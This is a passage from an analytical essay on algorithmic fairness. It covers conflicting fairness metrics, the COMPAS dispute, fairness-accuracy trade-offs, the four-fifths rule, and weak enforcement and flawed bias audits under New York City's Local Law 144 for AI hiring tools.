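Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every honest person scores 0% and every fraudster scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other solutions would exist. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

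Selection-rate parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Suppose the model flags a share c of the fraudsters and a share f of the honest people in both groups. It then flags 0.5c + 0.5f of group A and 0.2c + 0.8f of group B. These shares are equal only if c = f, which means the model flags honest people at the same rate as fraudsters and is useless.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that, well before machine learning raised the same problem, researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they could not all hold together. It also reports that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Whenever two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. This is a good argument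 against fairness certificates, but it is less informative about harm, because the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. The paper also finds that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining gap, so more testing does help.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between fairness metrics became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, software from the US company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with criminal records. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years and counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

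| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool labeled Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who reoffended, it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

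Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its case rested on precision, which was about the same for both races and slightly higher for Black defendants. It also measured how often a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. According to ProPublica, Northpointe's figures were 67% for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants, while ProPublica's were about 62% for both.

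The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal precision at the relevant cut-offs, and showed that the error rates therefore had to differ, because the base rates were 51% and 39%. Under the formula, if COMPAS had had its overall precision (61%) and miss rate (37%) in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, which accounts for 16 points of the actual 21-point gap.

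This explains the gap but does not justify it. Chouldechova considered a policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were twelve months in jail and the minimum were no jail time, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Criminal history did not account for the whole gap either. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

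The exact figures call for some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified an important problem in the samples ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Many later fairness papers use the same data.

### Ways around the conflict

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few people insist on in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of precision, miss rate and false positive rate remain possible if each may differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points they found many, as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points. This is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, including its approximate version. Under that version, nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly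 perfect prediction, but "nearly" can be fairly loose when the tolerance is 5 points.

In the fraud example, where the base rates are 30 points apart, whether the false positive rates fall within the 5-point tolerance depends on the model's accuracy. If the agency uses the whole tolerance on the other two metrics, with precision of 85% in group A and 80% in group B and miss rates of 25% and 20%, the false positive rates are 13% and 5%, which is too far apart. If a better model raises precision to 90% and 85%, the false positive rates fall to 8.3% and 3.5%, just within the tolerance. But honest people in group A are still more than twice as likely as those in group B to face an investigation. When errors are rare, a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference.

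Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets. For predicting employment in New York, they could satisfy all three metrics by sex and by race, however many people the model selected. For one Ukrainian school exam, they found no solution by sex, although the base rates were close (4% and 11%). They report that fair solutions are generally easier to find when base rates are near 50%. However, they searched for groups of people whose selection would satisfy the metrics by using records of what had actually happened to those people. Finding such a group proves that a fair selection exists, but a model that has to predict the future may not find it.

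Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but the records show only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people in the data probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders who commit the same crimes, the recorded gap in base rates is larger than the real one.

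Mismeasurement can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose investigators had found all the fraud in group A but only half of it in group B. Group B's true base rate is then 40%, and 200 of its 800 supposedly honest members are fraudsters. If the model flags these 200 at the same low rate as the 600 honest members, it catches 170 of the group's 400 fraudsters. The measured miss rate was 20% in both groups, but group B's true miss rate is 57.5%.

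Adjusting the data until the base rates match does not reliably remove disparities. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat equivalent applicants. The theorems also still apply to the true base rates unless those are equal.

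A system's purpose can favour one metric over the others. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that unequal miss rates matter most in programmes that hand out help, because a miss is a person in need who gets nothing. For punitive decisions such as denying bail, unequal false positive rates matter more. This reasoning seems right, and it weakens Northpointe's defence considerably, since a high-risk label could keep a defendant in jail. It would also favour equal false positive rates for the welfare agency, and Amsterdam faced the same choice with its own fraud model. But purpose doesn't always determine which metric to use. A recruiter's shortlist gives some applicants an opportunity and denies it to others, and the employer and applicants may reasonably want different metrics.

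### What fairness costs in accuracy

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines a separate question, whether a fairer model must also be less accurate, in the context of pretrial release. It assumes that a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible but counts each detention as a harm. The best rule is then to detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single cut-off, whatever their race. To equalise detention rates or false positive rates across races, the court generally needs a different cut-off for each race, for example detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. It will then release some people who are more dangerous than others it detains, so it either prevents less crime or jails more people. The paper's analysis of the Broward County data shows that this effect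 can be large.

Experiments by Rodolfa and colleagues suggest the opposite. They built models for four programmes that could help only a limited number of people. In Johnson County, Kansas, the model picked 500 people with a high risk of going to jail, so that the county could offer them mental health care. The other programmes dealt with housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador, and classroom projects that needed donations. Before correction, the models identified a much larger share of people in need from one group than from the other. In Kansas, that share was about 50% higher for white people than for others.

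The researchers then kept the total number of places fixed and set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the model identified the same share of people in need in both. They chose the cut-offs on older data and tested them on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that accuracy and fairness improved together in property valuation. US counties estimate the value of each home to set its property tax, and they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 95% of counties to simulate better valuation models. Adding details about the properties usually made the estimates more accurate, and gains in accuracy and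 fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. "Fairness" here means that owners pay tax in proportion to the value of their homes, which is different from equal error rates between races. But adding census data also reduced disparities linked to a neighbourhood's race and income.

These findings can be reconciled because a trade-off is unavoidable only for a model that already makes the best possible use of the available data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the best possible rule with the best rule under a fairness constraint, so in their analysis the constraint could never improve the result. County tax valuations are far from that limit. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, which left plenty of room to improve both accuracy and fairness. The strength of the constraint also matters. In *A Unifying Human-Centered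 AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy stayed fairly stable under mild fairness constraints and dropped visibly under strong ones, with erratic results on a dataset of only 1,000 people.

A provider therefore has to test its own system to find out whether making it fairer reduces accuracy, and by how much. It also has to check what the accuracy figure measures. If the records miss half the fraud in group B, a model that finds more of the unrecorded fraud will look less accurate, because the test counts those correct flags as errors.

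Rodolfa and colleagues achieved their results by treating people with the same score differently depending on their group, which may be illegal in the US. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that some legal scholars regard such race-aware systems as unlawful disparate treatment, while others accept them with safeguards. US employers may therefore be unable to use the correction that loses the least accuracy in an experiment.

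### What a law leaves open if it names no metric

Article 9 of the AI Act sets no fairness metric or maximum gap, so the vendor of the fraud model could test precision and miss rates and truthfully report no gap between the groups. A campaigner for group A could also truthfully report that the system puts honest members of the group under investigation four times as often. Because the article requires metrics that suit the system's purpose, a regulator could argue that a system that triggers investigations needs to be tested for false positives. But the vendor chooses the metric first and has an incentive to pick one on which its product does well.

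Such a law also does not specify whether to measure a gap in percentage points or as a ratio, or whose records to use to determine who actually committed fraud. The fraud example shows that either choice can change whether the same model is judged fair.

Naming a single metric has drawbacks too. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio, so its audits can't show whether a hiring tool overlooks qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones. A law that required equality on every metric would usually be impossible to satisfy. It would probably be more useful to make providers publish, for each group, the four counts in the first table of this section. Anyone could then calculate the selection rates, both error rates and the precision, and providers could not leave out the unfavorable ones. This works only where the actual outcomes eventually become known. In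 hiring, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is a practical reason to use selection rates instead.

### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

The four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8 for the impact ratio, comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Chien and colleagues report that the EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" that may be inappropriate in some circumstances. Many companies and researchers nevertheless treat 0.8 as the line between legal and illegal. Chien and colleagues say machine learning research has given the rule far too much weight and often misrepresents disparate impact law as a result.

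A low ratio can be a reason to look closer, but disparate impact also depends on whether the employer has a sufficient justification and whether it could have used a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The ratio measures neither. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may have a good defence, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may still face a claim, particularly if it turned down an equally good tool with a ratio of 0.95.

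The rule also ignores the number of people involved. If an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails, although selecting one more woman would have made it 1.0. If a large employer selects 10% of 100,000 men and 8.5% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes, although 1,500 fewer women were selected and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes both errors as typical of fixed cut-offs and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify cases with too little data to draw a conclusion. Pooling results across jobs and leaving out applicants of unknown race can also distort the ratio.

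The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a fraud model flags 3% of one group and 1% of another. The ratio for flags is 0.33, which fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio for people the model doesn't flag is 97/99, or 0.98, which passes. The rule compares the shares of applicants an employer selects, so a vendor that applies it to a system where being selected is a disadvantage can get either result.

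The rule also has little to do with disparate treatment. In one of the enforcement cases that Chien and colleagues analysed, the EEOC alleged that iTutor's recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, suppose 50 of the women and 40 of the men are above those ages, and the software selects a fifth of everyone else. The selection rates are 19.0% for women and 19.2% for men, so the impact ratio is 0.99, even though the software rejected all 90 older applicants.

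## Are the required assessments carried out?

The best evidence on premise one, that the rules cover the risky systems and somebody assesses them, comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance*, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

### What Local Law 144 requires

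The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or employees up for promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to such an office. Employment agencies located in the city also have to comply. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, explains these limits in a set of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers screening as well as the final hiring decision, but not software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. An employer whose software invited only men would therefore not need an audit of it under this law.

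The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. It covers only cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or recommendation, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer combines a vendor's score with years of experience and a recruiter's rating. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, the score no longer outweighs the others, and the law doesn't apply as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule them. The software and the applicants' scores can be identical in both cases.

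An employer that uses a covered tool has four main duties:

1. **Get an independent audit every year.** The auditor must not have helped to build or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.
2. **Have the auditor calculate impact ratios.** These compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Groups that make up less than 2% of the data can be left out. The data should come from real use of the tool, possibly pooled from several employers. If there are too few, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.
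3. **Publish a summary.** It has to give the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must keep it on its website for at least six months after it last uses the tool.
4. **Notify applicants who live in the city.** They must hear at least ten business days beforehand that the employer uses a tool and what it assesses. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A single standing notice on the careers page is enough.

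The law sets no pass mark, and the DCWP rule illustrates a valid audit with a fictional tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, an impact ratio of 0.33.

Under the New York City Administrative Code, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting. It also reports that job seekers can't sue under the law, so the threat of a fine depends on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

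### The first count

*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They searched in late October and early November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined job seeker might.

Of the 391 employers, 124 had no openings in the city at the time, so the other 267 are the fairer test. Among those 267 employers, the students found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%). Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

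These counts probably leave out some employers that complied. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers to check the findings, 26 replied and two supplied audits that the students had overlooked. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so we can infer little from it about warehouses or restaurants.

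A year later, the results were similar. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, for a total of 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten of the largest US companies, had one.

### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

The count doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone, and the city has no central register of audits to check against. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the employer had to comply.

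*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer has no such tool.
- It has one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is withholding it to limit its legal risk.
- It sends notices by email or post.
- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use a covered tool and so have no duty to publish. The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which is unknown. If all 267 employers with jobs in the city did, 5% complied with the duty to publish. If 50 did, 28% complied, and if only 14 did, all of them complied. These figures also assume that every employer that published an audit was required to. Some may have published out of caution, and one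 posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, which the law allows, though it used them elsewhere.

Some employers may also be hiding results. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Another employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

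Employers have a good reason not to publish their audit results. An impact ratio of 0.6 does not violate Local Law 144, but publishing it gives evidence to the EEOC and to any rejected applicant's lawyer. A legal adviser could reasonably conclude that a possible city fine for not publishing is the smaller risk.

### The state's audit of the enforcing agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The DCWP had identified one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's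 staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, and one company may account for several of them, so we can't conclude that 17 of the 32 companies failed to comply.

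How the DCWP chose the 32 companies is probably more revealing. It took them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it was checking employers that had made at least some effort. With that sample, the department could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the most serious kind of violation.

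The DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. One tester was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the DCWP, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Given the lost calls, this is weak evidence that employers were complying. Complaining is also difficult because the DCWP asks applicants for the name and type of the tool, which someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

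Mayuga acknowledged that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law in its final month gave it no new resources. The department's approach was "education-first". Lack of money wasn't the only problem, though. DLA Piper reports that the department didn't use its formal enforcement workbook, and that it didn't consult the city's technology office, which was available to provide technical help, when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

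The DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included tracking complaints properly, monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year, and asking for demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. These refusals matter more than most of the promises because nobody complains about the employers behind null compliance.

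### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office. Levine had been a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The department's first priorities under him were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*.

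In February the department showed that it can look for violations without waiting for complaints. DCWP (2026) announced inspections across the city and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in one week, as part of a campaign against agencies that exploit job seekers. Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, so similar inspections of hiring tools seem feasible.

Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself was slower to change. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to take that as a sign of low risk. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026). By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics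 division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among its early areas of focus and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

All this makes enforcement more likely than it was in 2025, but a bigger budget doesn't mean more employers have had their tools audited. Repeating the 2023 count on the same employers would roughly show whether anything has changed, especially if the department used its legal powers to ask the silent ones what software they use.

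### Public agencies also report on themselves

Public bodies have to know which systems they have before they can assess them. New York City's agencies list their algorithmic tools every year under a separate law, Local Law 35. The city relies on the agencies to report their own tools, which Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) discusses as a weakness. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools.

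Agencies may have produced that record by reporting more completely or just by using more AI, and nobody can tell which without an independent count of their systems. Private hiring lacks such a count too, although the city could presumably inspect its own departments' systems. Route Fifty also reports that the Comptroller found in 2025 that New York State had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies.

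### Weak enforcement or a flaw in the approach?

Defenders of risk-based governance can reply that New York enforced its law badly, so the low numbers are weak evidence about the approach itself. This reply has considerable merit. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems than the DCWP did in the same documents, which suggests that a better-prepared regulator would have caught more. Employers also had little incentive to comply. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of being caught after a full year of violations, its expected fine was at most about $5,500. A 50% chance would raise that to about $270,000 without any change to the law.

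It is less clear how much the DCWP could have done with its powers. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no proactive powers to investigate, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the staff are right, the department's inaction was partly a choice. The sweep of employment agencies doesn't settle the question, because the department can revoke those agencies' licences, which gives it leverage it lacks over most employers.

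But even perfect enforcement would leave a large gap, because employers can legally avoid the audit. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers that rely mainly on a hiring tool's score, ten publish an audit. When the city starts inspecting everyone, 40 publish audits and the other 60 reduce the score's weight until it no longer outweighs their other criteria. Compliance among the covered employers rises from 10% to 100%, yet 60 of the 100 systems still have no audit. Real employers have this option too, and the 23 that said the law didn't apply to them show how often firms place themselves outside it, rightly or wrongly.

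This problem may come partly from New York's particular choices rather than from risk-based governance in general. Any law that reserves its duties for riskier systems has to draw a line, and organisations near the line will have a reason to end up on the side with fewer duties. New York made avoiding the duties unusually easy. Its line depends on how an employer weighs criteria internally, which outsiders can't see, and employers don't have to justify their decision to anyone. Vendors, who know the most about the tools, have no duty to get them audited.

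Connecticut and Illinois cover more AI systems than New York does, but neither requires anyone to assess them. Cunningham and Witt describe Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027 and covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A score that counts for a third of the decision would probably qualify. The bill requires notices but no bias audit. Illinois has gone further since January 2026 by making it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in the employment decisions its law covers. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include generative AI. Illinois also requires a notice but no audit.

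The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. Its main duties fall on the provider, so an employer can't avoid them by changing how much weight it gives a score. Authorities can also demand the provider's documents, which makes it easier to investigate when nothing has been disclosed. But the provider still makes the first decision about whether its system is high-risk, so providers could avoid the assessments as employers could in New York, unless authorities also check the systems that providers have classified as low-risk. Bank supervisors already work in roughly this way, examining lenders without waiting for a complaint.

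Better enforcement would help, but firms could still decide that the law doesn't apply to them without telling anyone. The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or a short statement explaining why the law doesn't apply. Some of those statements would be wrong, but the department could check a sample, and an employer that used such software and filed nothing would clearly be in breach.

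## Do audits find the discrimination that exists?

An auditor can follow every rule and still miss discrimination. Premise two is that assessment finds the discrimination that exists. Whether it does depends on which people the auditor tests, what she compares and how she combines the results.

### Three ways to test a system

In the warehouse example, an auditor could test the CV-scoring software in three ways. She could use the employer's records to compare the scores of the men and women who actually applied. She could write pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and see whether the software scores them differently. Or she could generate a set of fictional applicants by computer and run her calculations on those.

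| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real decision records | Gaps between groups, whatever the cause | Why a gap exists and whether it is justified; applicants who gave no race or sex; people who never applied |
| Pairs of fictitious applicants | Unequal treatment of equivalent applicants | Neutral criteria that disadvantage a group; any characteristic that the pairs do not vary |
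| Artificial data | Faults in situations the auditor chooses, such as very small groups | Anything that depends on what real applicants are like |

These methods can give different results for the same software even when applied correctly. A penalty for career gaps would show up in the employer's records but not in a paired test. If the software adds points for male names but the women who apply have better CVs, the records may show equal scores, while a paired test would reveal the bonus. A clean result therefore rules out only the kind of discrimination that the chosen method can detect.

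### What the New York audits contain

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 are supposed to use real records where enough exist. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed the 44 public reports they had collected, which contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear.

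In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. This doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because one audit contains many ratios, some of them for small groups whose rates vary a lot by chance. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of the 386 individual ratios in 13 earlier reports were above 0.8. Among the sets of results that contained a low ratio, 41% had a non-white group below four-fifths of the white rate, and the other 59% showed no clear pattern. The 53% is better read as the share of audits with something to investigate, though the law does not require anyone to investigate it.

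Auditors didn't always calculate impact ratios the same way either. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires, yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

Some of the test data had no connection with real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so about half of every group scores above the median and the ratios are close to 1, however the tool treats real applicants. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

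Even with real records, auditors who count how many people score above the median can be checking the wrong part of the score range, because few employers interview half their applicants. If 500 men and 500 women applied to the warehouse, 250 of each could score above the median, and the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. The recruiter could still open the files of only 64 men and 36 women, a ratio of 0.56.

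Auditors may pool several employers' data, so an applicant often can't tell how relevant an audit is to the employer that posted it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analysis. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. Nearly all the audits covered only the race and sex categories that the law names. Such an audit would not have caught software that rejected older applicants, as the EEOC alleged iTutor's did.

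### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The law does not require auditors to estimate how much the missing data could affect the results.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for it. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and another X applicants are of unknown group, then

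S/(A + X) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (S + X)/(A + X)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them.

Suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. The reported selection rate for Black applicants is 50%, but the true rate could be as low as 33% (50/150) if all 50 unknown applicants were Black and rejected, or as high as 67% (100/150) if all 50 were Black and selected. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.83, which looks fine. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11, so the data can't show whether Black applicants do much worse than that group or somewhat better.

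When the researchers applied the formula to audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is a worst case, since unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. These percentages measure how often an audit can't support a reassuring ratio, not how many tools have a disparity.

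Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone's race, because the tool has also scored the applicants whose race is unknown. If it selected 20 of those 50, then in the worst case the 30 it rejected are Black and the other 20 are not, and the selection rate for Black applicants is 50/130, or 38%. In the best case the reverse is true, and the rate is 70/120, or 58%. The impact ratio then lies between 0.64 and 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues recommend, partly for this reason, that auditors publish results for applicants of unknown race or sex.

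### How pooling hides disparities

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for white applicants |
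| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs and gets a perfect score when the auditor adds them together.

Pooling results across jobs can also show a racial gap that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool recommends 68 white and 32 Black applicants. The pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.47.

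The pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues shows how much pooling can hide in practice. It covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, the vendor trained a model to use game results to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model scored applicants between 0 and 1, and the vendor recommended those above 0.5, about 58% on average. An employer with thousands of applications would probably never look at the rest.

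Across all positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. The vendor's own researchers had already published a pooled analysis with the same result. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, meaning that

z = (difference in selection rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

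was at least 1.96, where p is the two groups' combined selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. For the finance job in the table, z = 0.2/0.071, or about 2.8, so it would count.

By that standard, 17.6% of the positions with enough data had adverse impact on Black applicants. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That left 10.6% of positions, which had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, another 11,500 applications from Black applicants and 29,300 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

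Probably little of this comes from opposite gaps canceling out, as they did in the warehouse and finance example. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so there were few large gaps in that direction to offset the others. More likely, many positions with small gaps or none diluted the large gaps.

In a study the vendor paid for, outside researchers had inspected seven of its debiased models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The two studies' findings are compatible, since the seven may have been among the better models, and a model that meets a constraint on its training data may not meet it on later applicants.

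The records end before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, so they can't show whether the city's audits changed anything. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge data from different positions and employers. An auditor who did that with these records would have reported ratios above 0.8 for every racial group, and could have missed disparities that the records show.

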